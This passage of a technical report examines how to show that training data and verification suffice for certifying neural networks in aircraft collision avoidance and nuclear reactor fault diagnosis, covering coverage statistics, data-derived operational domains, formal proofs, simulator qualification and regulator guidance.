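| LM-16 | Confirm that the checks on the trained model are complete | Performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters |

None of the four objectives includes a numerical threshold. EASA expects developers to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert work. It also advises them to set requirements for their statistical technique before applying it, because a developer who chooses afterwards can pick a test that the data pass.

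Test data should ideally come from the real world, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more elaborate model, and allows all of their test data to come from the high-fidelity original. A network that copies a table seems to fit this exception. Testing the network against the table can show that the copy is faithful but cannot reveal a mistake in the table.

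In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list evidence for certifying networks that stop learning before they enter service. They too want data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and they do not specify how much evidence would be enough.

EASA's guidance is not binding law. In November 2025, the agency opened its first formal consultation on AI rules, proposing detailed specifications on trustworthiness. EASA presents this proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would add the general framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation.

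Industry is writing a matching standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. Some companion documents have later targets, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, which EUROCAE lists for June 2027. Developers who use that technique will therefore probably wait longer for guidance.

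### Choosing the right proportions

To check whether data are representative, a developer needs to know what distribution they should represent. An August 2026 study by the German Aerospace Center, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, proposes an order of preference for finding each parameter's target distribution. Developers should use real-world data if they have any, then a trusted reference simulation, then an assumption grounded in physics, and then expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, they should flag the parameter as undefined. They should also record the reason for each choice.

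The researchers applied the method to 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. Each row is a snapshot of the state variables during an encounter. The simulator generated random trajectories starting about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft began to follow the network's advice automatically about 30 seconds before the closest approach. The researchers had not designed these simulations to cover the ODD, and the simulations were narrow in some respects. In the HCAS runs the aircraft always flew at 865 feet per second, and in the VCAS runs the intruder never climbed or descended.

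For this demonstration, the researchers based every target on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They assumed that an aircraft's vertical rate follows a normal distribution, because aircraft usually fly near steady rates and rarely reach extreme ones. They assumed time to closest approach follows a uniform distribution, because a simulator that records at fixed intervals during a countdown produces about the same number of rows for each second.

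The assumption about vertical rates concerns how aircraft fly and could be wrong, but the assumption about time follows from how the simulator records data. Almost any data recorded this way will match it, so a good score for time is weak evidence that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

### Comparing the data with the target

The next step is to divide each parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and compare the share of rows in each bin with the target share. Let Pᵢ be the target share for bin i, Qᵢ the observed share and n the number of rows. The chi-squared statistic is

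χ² = n × Σ (Qᵢ − Pᵢ)² ÷ Pᵢ.

A developer compares χ² with the values that chance would produce if the data came from the target distribution. If a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time, the test rejects the data. EASA lists chi-squared among the tests that may apply to simple parameters such as altitude.

The difficulty is the factor n. As the data set grows, χ² grows in proportion, even if the mismatch stays the same. Almost no real data set matches its target exactly, so a large enough one nearly always fails. The study therefore uses two measures that do not grow with n. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

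D = Σ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ ÷ Qᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and becomes large when a bin contains much less data than it should. For an empty bin it would be infinite, so the researchers give each empty bin a share of one in a million. Cramér's V removes n from the chi-squared statistic:

V = √(χ² ÷ n).

To see how the measures behave, suppose encounters fall into three bins, according to whether the intruder is far below, near the aircraft's own level or far above, with a target of 5%, 90% and 5%. Set A holds 4%, 92% and 4%, which is close to the target. Set B holds 0%, 95% and 5%, so it has no intruders far below.

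| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| χ² with 1,000 rows | 4.4 | 52.8 |
| χ² with 1.97 million rows | 8,756 | 103,972 |
| D | 0.0025 (excellent) | 0.49 (poor) |
| V | 0.067 (excellent) | 0.23 (moderate) |

With three bins, the test rejects any χ² above 5.99. Set A passes with 1,000 rows but fails with about 1,350 or more, even though its proportions are the same. Set A's D and V values are excellent at any size.

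The two measures differ on set B, whose empty bin contributes 0.54 to D but only 0.05 to V². D is more sensitive to missing data, which is useful for safety, but it depends partly on the arbitrary value assigned to empty bins. If that value were one in a billion instead of one in a million, D for set B would be 0.84, and the set's rating would drop from poor to fail.

The simulation data behaved like set A. For time to closest approach in VCAS, the chi-squared test rejected the data with every number of bins the researchers tried, although the distribution was almost exactly uniform. They attribute the rejection to sample size. Another likely cause is that the test assumes independent rows, while successive snapshots of one encounter are closely related. A million snapshots contain much less information than a million separate encounters, and neither D nor V corrects for this.

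In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested whether the durations of flight phases followed normal distributions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that small samples and sparsely filled bins made these tests less reliable. The common rule is that the target distribution should predict at least five rows in every bin.

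### What the simulations covered

The study calls a parameter representative if every bin contains at least one row and both D and V are within tolerance, for example rated "good" or better. "Good" means D below 0.15 and V below 0.20. A parameter fails outright if D reaches 0.50 or V reaches 0.40.

| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
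| VCAS: own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| HCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| HCAS: intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
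| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters met both conditions. Of the four that failed, relative altitude is the most instructive. Nearly 90% of its bins contained data, but most rows lay within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, while the target distribution spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. Counting only the filled bins would have shown a modest gap at the edges, but not the shortage of data between the edges and the 500-foot band.

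The failure may be partly due to the assumed target distribution. The researchers concede that realistic encounters cluster near small relative altitudes, and they suggest using a distribution from air-traffic surveillance instead. The same data could then score much better.

The ratings for V also need caution, because the reported values are hard to reconcile with the formula. When data are close to their target, D is about V² ÷ 2, as in set A above. For distance in HCAS, V² ÷ 2 is about 0.0002, but the reported D is about 100 times as large. For relative altitude, a V of 0.17 would limit D to less than 0.4, but the reported D is 1.04.

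A probable explanation is that the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one. The study's discussion describes V as normalised by the "degrees of freedom", which is that number. Undoing this division removes nearly all the discrepancy for distance and raises V for relative altitude from 0.17 to about 1.7, far beyond the threshold for failure. If this explanation is right, the two measures agreed about altitude, and a developer who relied on the "good" rating would have accepted badly skewed data.

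EASA prescribes no thresholds, so the researchers chose their own for D from common interpretations in the statistical literature and adapted those for V from a textbook on statistics for the behavioural sciences. They describe both scales as engineering guidance and say that a formal certification argument would need limits tied to each parameter's importance for safety. Nobody has yet shown how much the risk of collision changes when D is 0.15 instead of 0.05.

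All these figures also treat parameters one at a time. Suppose that altitude and time each fill 100 bins in perfect proportion, but high altitudes occur only with long times and low altitudes only with short ones. Both parameters would get perfect scores, even though the data could cover as few as 100 of the 10,000 combinations.

### Looking for missing combinations

In April 2026, Stefani and colleagues applied their coverage ratio for combinations of bins to VCAS, also using 1.97 million rows of earlier simulation data. They used the grid from the example at the start of this section, with 30-foot bins for relative altitude and one-second bins for time.

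The researchers took their first rule for removing irrelevant combinations from physics. They counted a conflict as the two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically at their closest approach. If the intruder flies level and the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap closes by at most 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the current gap is no larger than

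100 + 53.3 × τ feet.

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so a gap of 1,000 feet is irrelevant. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range of 1,500 feet is relevant. Under a second rule, the researchers removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

Together the rules removed about 60% of the 192,000 combinations, leaving 76,416. The simulations had reached only 2,001 of those left, or 2.62%. They had reached 6,455 of the original 192,000, so the rules removed more than two-thirds of the combinations with data. This is plausible for simulations in which the aircraft flies on after an avoidance manoeuvre, since many snapshots would show the two aircraft separating.

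The low figure is less alarming than it looks, because covering the 74,415 missing combinations would take far fewer than 74,415 new simulations. The method lists the missing combinations, and a program can convert them into starting conditions. Each simulated encounter then passes through many combinations as the time counts down. The researchers also set a stricter standard than LM-16 seems to require. They counted all 76,416 full combinations of the three parameters, while covering every pair of values would mean 11,120 pairs.

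Before the 60% cut, the researchers had already reduced the full grid from 55,296,000 combinations to 192,000 by merging all nine previous advisories into one bin and fixing the intruder's vertical rate. They reasoned that the previous advisory keeps advice consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the network receives the previous advisory as an input, so its advice can be right after one previous advisory and wrong after another, and a single data point would still count as coverage for all nine.

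The result applies only to intruders in level flight, because the intruder's vertical rate is fixed at zero. If the intruder could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap could close twice as fast, and the whole altitude range would matter from about 13 seconds instead of 26. Some combinations that the first rule removed would then have to be included again.

Removing diverging encounters is also questionable. Two aircraft moving apart are in no danger as long as they continue to do so, but the network still issues advisories in those states, and a wrong instruction to reverse could bring the aircraft back together. Tests that leave these states out would miss that error. A safer rule would remove a state only if no available advisory could turn it into a conflict.

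Any count of coverage can also miss a gap if the description of the operational design domain (ODD) lacks a parameter. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) uses the term "novelty" for data that appear to lie inside an ODD only because of such an omission. Suppose two encounters have the same relative altitude, own vertical rate and time, but one intruder is level and the other is climbing. An ODD without the intruder's vertical rate places both in the same bin, although they may need opposite advice.

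### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD before anyone collects data. This is difficult when conditions depend on one another in complicated ways, as weather and landing speed do. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the ODD from recorded states.

Their method surrounds each recorded state with a smooth hill that is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the heights α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on combine into a single score:

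α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two recorded states each contribute 0.6, for example, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its score is above a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold using held-out recorded states, so that it wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of similar states, such as 10%. They can also mark known bad conditions, and the method then narrows the range over which nearby recorded states contribute until those conditions fall outside the ODD.

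This follows the shape of the data more closely than drawing a boundary around all the points. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the middle of the VCAS data and checked whether each method still included it in the ODD. The outer boundary wrongly included 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers marked the region's recorded points as excluded.

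The team then compared the calculated ODDs with the known ones, using a million test conditions for each network. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain. The team deliberately placed half of the test conditions close to recorded states, so the share of valid conditions accepted is probably lower over the whole domain.

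Christensen and colleagues acknowledge their method's main danger, that it finds where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. The resulting operational design domain includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records unless somebody marks them as unsafe, and it omits valid conditions that never appear.

This makes any later coverage check circular, because a data set will almost completely cover an ODD derived from it. Collecting less data would even make high coverage easier to reach, because the ODD would shrink too. A foreseeable emergency that is missing from the records would not count as a gap, although the aircraft could still encounter it.

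Experts can also specify an ODD too narrowly. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component for take-off with a specified limit of Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off, so either the component is not meant for them or a requirement is missing. Flight records could reveal the mismatch. It is therefore sensible to compare a data-derived ODD with one that experts wrote independently, because each can reveal omissions in the other. Christensen and colleagues also propose using a data-derived ODD in flight to trigger an alarm when the aircraft leaves the recorded conditions.

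### Proof between the data points

Even with data in every box of the grid, the network could still give the wrong advice between the tested points. Statistics can limit this risk, and EASA asks developers for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how far the error rate in service could exceed the error rate in training. One classical bound is

gap < √((d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N),

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1.97 million independent examples, a complexity of 10,000 and δ of 5%, the bound is about 0.17. It would allow the error rate to be 17 percentage points higher in service than in training, which is useless for collision avoidance. EASA likewise finds that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

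Formal verification takes a different approach. It is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. Consider a toy network that must choose between climbing and descending. The intruder is between 200 and 230 feet above the aircraft, and the closest approach is 20 to 21 seconds away. With h for the relative altitude in feet and τ for the time in seconds, the network first computes

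a = max(0, 0.01 × h − 0.1 × τ).

It then computes the advantage of descending over climbing as 1 − 2a. In this box, 0.01 × h lies between 2.0 and 2.3, and 0.1 × τ lies between 2.0 and 2.1. Their difference is therefore between −0.1 and 0.3, so a is between 0 and 0.3, and the advantage of descending is between 0.4 and 1. Because this advantage is always positive, the network advises descending everywhere in the box.

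Real networks have many such units in several layers. This calculation assumes the worst case for every unit at once, even if those worst cases cannot occur together, so the limits become looser with each layer. If the final range includes zero, the result is inconclusive. The verification program can then divide the box into smaller ones and repeat the calculation on each, until it proves the property, finds an input that violates it or runs out of time.

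EASA calls formal methods promising for checking robustness but says they currently appear limited to local evaluations. This is a serious restriction for most networks. If a network has only a few bounded inputs, however, engineers can divide the whole ODD into boxes and attempt a local proof in each. Together, the successful proofs then cover a large part of the domain. This approach is infeasible for a camera image with a million pixels because there are too many inputs to divide.

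People still have to choose which properties to check. Requiring the network to give the same advice as the table everywhere would be too strict, since the network will inevitably place the boundary between "climb" and "no advice" slightly differently. A better property might forbid advice that moves the aircraft towards a nearby intruder. Any property people forget goes unchecked, much like a condition left out of an ODD.

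A proof about a single advisory also does not establish that a whole encounter ends safely. To prove that, engineers have to follow all the states that could result from each possible advisory, second by second, and show that none leads to a collision. This requires assumptions about how quickly pilots respond and how sharply either aircraft can manoeuvre. The proof does not apply if an intruder manoeuvres more sharply than assumed.

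The network on the aircraft may differ slightly from the one that engineers verified, because moving it to aircraft hardware can change its numerical precision. EASA asks developers to show that such conversions preserve the properties they established, and expects this to require specific methods such as formal verification.

### Falling back on the table

Some boxes will remain unproven. For those, engineers can retrain the network and try again, or keep the original table. If they keep the table, the design is a hybrid, in which a conventional program determines which box the current state belongs to. If engineers have proved the network's behaviour in that box, the program uses the network. Otherwise it looks up the answer in the part of the table that the aircraft still carries.

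If 5% of the boxes in the 2-gigabyte example remained unproven, the aircraft would need to store about 100 megabytes of the table, plus the network and an index of the boxes. This would preserve most of the memory savings. If half of the boxes were unproven, there would be much less reason to use a network.

Engineers would also have to verify the switching. When an aircraft crosses from a box that uses the network into one that uses the table, the advice could change from climb to descend even though each answer is acceptable by itself. The previous advisory helps prevent such reversals, which is another reason not to merge its nine values when measuring coverage. The design also needs a separate response for states outside the ODD, where neither the network nor the table has a verified answer.

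In the hybrid design, if the training data contain too few examples from some region, the network will probably imitate the table badly there and the proof will fail. The aircraft then uses the table in that region, so the coverage gap increases memory use but does not reduce safety, provided that the table is sound and the properties capture every dangerous error. The design also requires a table, which is possible here only because a few numbers describe the whole encounter.

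## Plant records and simulators for nuclear reactor monitoring

Nuclear engineers have no table of correct answers like the one used to label every training example for the collision-avoidance networks. They want a network that identifies the current fault or accident from a plant's sensor readings, because many readings change at once in an emergency and operators have to find the cause quickly. Such a network takes about the last minute of pressures, temperatures, flows and water levels, and calculates a probability for each condition on a fixed list.

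In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. Thin tubes in the generators separate this water from the water that boils to drive the turbine. If the pressure falls and the air around the reactor becomes humid, a pipe has probably broken inside the reactor building. If radioactivity appears in the steam instead, one of the thin tubes has probably broken. Operators follow different procedures for the two accidents, so a wrong diagnosis could lead them to operate the wrong valves. The network needs many examples of both accidents to learn the difference, but real plants have produced very few.

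### Decades of steady running

Most of a plant's archive shows steady operation near full power. The rest is mainly start-ups, planned shutdowns and a few automatic shutdowns (trips). If a certain kind of pipe break happens on average once in 10,000 years of running one reactor, a plant with 40 years of records has about a 0.4% chance of having recorded one. Pooling 40 years of records from each of 400 reactors would give an expected 1.6 breaks, probably in plants with different pipes, pumps and sensors.

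The shortage gets worse as plants run better. The American Nuclear Society (2019), which publishes the US standard for training simulators, says that many plants now run steadily through the whole fuel cycle, so operators experience fewer events than they used to. It wants simulators to supply the missing experience. A network has the same shortage, but an operator also knows some physics and can reason about an accident that nobody has rehearsed.

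The archive is still useful for testing. It contains the noise and quirks of the plant's own sensors, so engineers can replay it to the network and count the false alarms.

### Three ways to obtain accidents

A control-room training simulator replicates one plant's control room, using computer models that respond in real time to the trainees' actions. An instructor can simulate a leak, and a developer can record the resulting readings.

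Physics codes are programs that engineers use for safety analysis. They divide the pipes and vessels into small volumes and calculate how mass, energy and momentum pass between them over time. GRS's *ATHLET Validation Manual* (2026) describes a German code with separate models for fluid flow, heat transfer, nuclear heat and control systems. Engineers check such codes against experiments in scaled test facilities, which typically use electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, because they can't break a pipe in a working reactor to run a test. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, published an exercise in which several teams calculated experiments at MASLWR, a test facility at Oregon State University. Teams did some of the calculations without having seen the measurements. These blind calculations are stronger evidence, because a team that knows the answer can adjust its model until it fits.

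A simulation code that agrees with measurements from a test facility may still be inaccurate for a full-size plant. For instance, halving every dimension of a vessel doubles its wall area relative to its volume, so the smaller vessel loses heat faster. Engineers have to argue that the code handles such differences correctly.

Open data sets are the easiest to obtain. NPPAD, for example, contains accident data generated by PCTRAN, a reactor simulator that runs on a personal computer. Researchers can compare methods on the same examples, but the examples represent a typical plant rather than the one where the network might run.

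The choice of which accidents to simulate can leave gaps in coverage. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) used a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese reactor with three coolant loops, because real fault data are hard to get. The runs cover normal operation and three types of accident, each with 20 rupture sizes, and record 26 variables every second for 15 minutes. Every run is at full power and every rupture is in loop 1, so the data include no accidents at lower power or in the other two loops, where pipes can also break.

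*A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* (2024) covers more power levels, using a model of the AP1000, an American reactor design. It simulates six faults at 50%, 75% and 100% of full power, and three combined faults, such as a coolant pipe and a steam pipe breaking together, at full power only. The data therefore cover 21 of the 27 possible pairings of fault and power level (78%), and the six missing are all combined faults at reduced power. A network trained on these data could wrongly learn that reduced power rules out a combined fault.

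### How a training simulator qualifies

Before licensing reactor operators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines them on simulators, so it needs evidence that each simulator behaves like its plant. Owners usually supply this evidence by following ANSI/ANS-3.5, a standard first published in 1979. The 2018 edition has five kinds of performance test. The criteria below come from NRC explanations of the 1998 and 2009 editions.

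| Test | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|
| Steady state | Certain readings agree with the plant's to within 2% |
| Transient | After a fault, readings change in the right direction, and the simulator produces the same alarms and automatic actions as the plant |
| Scenario-based | A scenario meets similar criteria before candidates face it in an examination |
| Core performance | The simulated core gives acceptable results in the tests that engineers perform on the real one |
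| Post-event | The simulator reproduces an event that happened at the plant, without significant deviation from the sequence |

*Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), an early working draft of NRC guidance, quotes the legal definition of performance testing, which is a comparison with "actual or predicted" plant performance. For most accidents, no actual performance is available for comparison, and NRC staff explained in 2003 and 2004 that a detailed engineering analysis then provides the best estimate. That analysis often comes from a physics code. A simulator's behaviour in an accident may therefore have been compared only with another model, which engineers validated on a scaled facility.

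The criteria are also loosest in severe emergencies. According to the same staff answers, comparing detailed charts of each reading may be impractical deep into the emergency procedures, so experts need only confirm that key readings moved in the expected direction and that the right alarms sounded. In *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training*, Elliott (1980) circulated a stricter proposed revision that would have required changes of the right size and timing as well as the right direction.

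The 2018 edition dropped the previous edition's list of malfunctions because many did not apply to new reactor designs. Owners now choose which faults to simulate by analysing what their operators need to practise. The working group considered including emergency drills and long accidents like the one at Fukushima, but left both out of scope. A fully qualified simulator can therefore omit accidents that a diagnostic network should recognise.

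The catalogue entry for the 2018 edition of ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* lists it as reaffirmed in 2024. The NRC has taken longer to formally accept this edition. Its 2022 working draft still endorsed the 2009 edition, and in April 2026 it invited comments on a new version, DG-1384, which endorses the 2018 edition. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) states that simulators should have sufficient scope and fidelity for operating tests, for the regular retraining of licensed operators, and for the practice at changing the reactor's power that applicants need before they can get a licence. Following the guide would be voluntary.

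None of the three uses is to train machine-learning software. The American Nuclear Society says its standard does not preclude other activities and encourages people to apply it to them "in whole or in part". A developer can therefore use the standard's tests, but has to decide whether they suit this purpose.

### What an operator ignores and a network may not

Qualification is meant to avoid negative training, which means teaching operators something that would be wrong in the real plant. Under Elliott's proposal, operators should notice no difference, within the agreed tolerances, between the simulator's instruments and the plant's. This test is sensible for people but inadequate for a network, which can learn from differences that no operator would notice.

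Sensor noise is the simplest example. Suppose a real pressure gauge fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05 megapascals, about 0.3% of a typical reading, while the simulator outputs a steady value. In the simulator, a small leak that lowers the pressure by 0.02 megapascals is unmistakable because nothing else changes the reading. A network trained on these data might learn to report a leak whenever the pressure differs from normal by at least that much. In the real plant, noise alone would then trigger a leak report on about 69% of healthy readings.

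The leak is still detectable in the plant, because averaging 100 independent readings cuts the noise to 0.005 megapascals, a quarter of the pressure drop. But a network will learn to average only if its training data contain noise. Elliott's proposal allowed owners to add instrument error to the displayed values, so a developer who records the values before that step would record no instrument noise, even if the trainees saw it on their panels.

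Real sensors slowly drift out of calibration, and operators catch this by comparing instruments that measure the same thing. If a simulator leaves out drift, a slow fall in one pressure reading can only come from a leak, so a network trained on its data may diagnose a leak when the gauge is drifting.

Some patterns in simulated data come from the simulation program. A physics code may switch from one formula to another when water starts to boil, which can leave a small kink in the calculated pressure. If the kink appears only in certain accidents, a network can use it to identify them. A network could also rely on the timing of the runs. In the CPR1000 data, each transient begins after 40 seconds of steady running, so a network that receives whole runs could learn to look for a change at that moment, although a real accident can start at any time. A related problem occurs in reinforcement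 learning when a controller learns to exploit a simulator's errors.

Even the 2% tolerance is less strict than it appears, because a network can combine readings. Water enters a typical core at about 290°C and leaves at about 325°C, a rise of 35°C. If the simulator's inlet temperature is 2% too high and its outlet temperature 2% too low, both are within tolerance, but the rise is only about 23°C, a third less than in the plant. Elliott's proposal also required the simulator to balance its heat flows, which would reveal an error this large. A smaller error could pass and still affect a network that relies on the difference between the two temperatures.

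Developers can reduce these problems by adding realistic noise and drift, varying when faults start, and mixing runs from several simulation codes. They still need to check whether these changes worked. The CPR1000 study split its data 6:2:2 for training, tuning and testing, but the test data come from the same simulator as the training data, so a network that relied on the simulator's errors could still score well.

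Testing a network on a different simulator from the one used to train it would be more informative than testing it on the same one, provided that the two do not share physics code. A test loop would supply data from real sensors and real boiling water, but not at the scale of the plant. Recordings of real reactor trips come from the plant itself but contain only mild events. A network would have to do well on all three tests before anyone could reasonably expect it to recognise a real accident, and even then the evidence would be indirect.

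### Training on a simulator with deliberate errors

One experiment with a mismatched simulator comes from nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors check that nobody has removed uranium from a plant. Real plants supply no records of theft, so Shoman and Honnold (2022) had the same shortage of examples as reactor engineers. In *The Power of Priors*, they simulated an enrichment plant, with 144 measured or derived quantities for every hour of a year, and trained a network to classify each 200-hour window as normal or as containing a loss.

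The network was tested on three ways of removing the same amount of uranium, from scenario 1, the easiest to detect, to scenario 3, the hardest. In the first experiment, it trained on only one scenario at a time. It then trained on data that was deliberately unlike real theft. One version had the same loss everywhere in the plant at once, and another, called "random chaos", had losses of random size and duration at every location. Training on such data forces the network to learn which measurements respond to losses in general.

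Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and the share of losses that the network detects (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect score is 1. For data without any loss, the score is for recognising normal windows instead. Every window in those data is normal, so a "normal" verdict is always right and precision is 1. The share of false alarms, in the last column, is therefore 1 − F1 ÷ (2 − F1).

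| Training data | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | No loss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 only | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | About 0% |
| Scenario 2 only | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 4% |
| Scenario 3 only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Small loss everywhere | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Large loss everywhere | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 1.00 | About 0% |
| Small loss at a random place | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 55% |
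| Large loss at a random place | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 4% |
| Random chaos | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 23% |

A network trained on one scenario almost completely failed on the others, scoring at most 0.14. The artificial losses raised these scores considerably. Shoman and Honnold judge random chaos and the small loss everywhere best overall, because only these two gave moderate scores on all three scenarios.

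The gain in generalisation came with more false alarms. A year contains about 44 separate 200-hour windows, so a false-alarm rate of 23% would mean about ten false alarms a year, each of which inspectors might have to investigate. Networks trained on large losses raised almost no false alarms but missed scenario 3. The gain in generalisation is real, but none of these networks would be ready to use.

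The final experiment tested how errors in the simulator affect the network. Shoman and Honnold shifted the average temperatures and pressures in the training data away from their true values, then tested the network on unshifted data. For the scenario it had trained on, it scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.96, no worse overall than before. An analysis of which inputs influenced its answers found that it relied mainly on estimates of uranium mass, which the researchers had not shifted, and hardly at all on temperature and pressure. This may explain why the shifts did not lower its overall performance. Shoman and Honnold conclude that a simulator may need high accuracy only for the measurements that matter to the task.

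This idea could save developers from modelling a whole plant precisely, but the evidence for it is narrow. The shifted simulator supplied only the single-scenario training data, so nobody tested the artificial losses and the simulator errors together. The experiment also left the important inputs correct, and Shoman and Honnold expect that shifting the mass estimates would have reduced performance.

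Developers may not be able to save the same effort with a reactor network. Temperatures and pressures distinguish one accident from another, so they are likely to be the important inputs. Developers also need to know which inputs matter before they can decide where to focus their work on the simulator. If they find out by analysing a network trained on a faulty simulator, the faults may have determined which inputs that network uses.

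### What the regulators say

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a paper of non-binding principles. It sorts AI systems by how much harm their failure could do and how far they act without people. In principle, operators have time to check the output of a diagnostic network that only advises them. But the regulators warn that people may stop checking a system once they find it is usually right, and then they are no longer an effective backup.

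Most seriously, the regulators state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. A developer could apply the 3/p rule by simulating 30,000 accidents over a few weeks and counting the network's errors, but this would only measure how often the network fails on the simulator's accidents. Converting the result into a rate for the plant would require knowing how the simulator's accidents differ from the plant's. The regulators also argue that most AI systems have too many internal states for testing alone to provide significant assurance.

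The regulators distinguish data drift, in which the original data no longer represent current operation, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the process that produces the data. A reactor changes every time its owner refuels it, replaces a pump or recalibrates a sensor. If human trainees practise power changes on a simulator to qualify for a licence, the rules already require the simulator to reproduce the plant's most recent load of fuel. A network trained before refuelling would have learned from the previous core. Retraining is the obvious remedy, but the regulators caution that it can introduce new errors, so developers would have to repeat their tests each time.

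Moving a network to a new setting carries similar risks. The paper gives the example of a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. An owner might want to reuse it in a room with safety equipment, but its development did not cover the conditions there. The same concern applies to transferring a diagnostic network from one reactor to a supposedly identical one.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has explored how a regulator might assess such a network. Its RegLab project brought regulators, plant operators and developers together to work through a hypothetical case in which AI looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to the agency's summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants stressed that having data is not enough and wanted it to be high-quality, well-governed and representative. They also concluded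 that explaining an AI system's output is insufficient by itself for uses with high safety consequences.

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) makes practical suggestions, including independent verification of data, records that let an auditor trace each item to its origin, and tight limits that stop a system from working outside the conditions it trained on. These demands are reasonable, but they don't answer the hardest question about simulated accidents, which is whether they match real ones. An auditor can trace a simulated pipe break to a particular run of a particular code and still not know whether a real break would look like it.

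More specific US guidance is still some way off. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that a contractor identified 71 NRC regulatory guides with potential gaps where AI might be used. The contractor found that existing AI standards do not readily fill these gaps and recommended, among other things, new guidance on data quality and on systematic testing for rare events. The working group preferred guidance for particular uses to new regulations, and noted that applicants and reviewers both find completeness hard to assess without guidance.

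### Recognising unfamiliar readings

A diagnostic network assigns probabilities only to a fixed list of events. If the real event is not on the list, the probabilities still add up to 100%, and the network may assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Out-of-distribution detection can warn operators that the readings are unlike the training data.

One simple method is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far readings lie from their average, while allowing for the fact that some readings normally rise and fall together. For two readings it is

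d² = (a² − 2r × a × b + b²) ÷ (1 − r²),

where a and b are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them.

Reactor power and the temperature of the water leaving the core might have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², is 4.2. If power is two above and temperature two below, d² is 80. Separate alarms on each instrument, set at three standard deviations, would not go off in either case, but the much larger d² distinguishes the second, in which power is high and the water is cooler than average.

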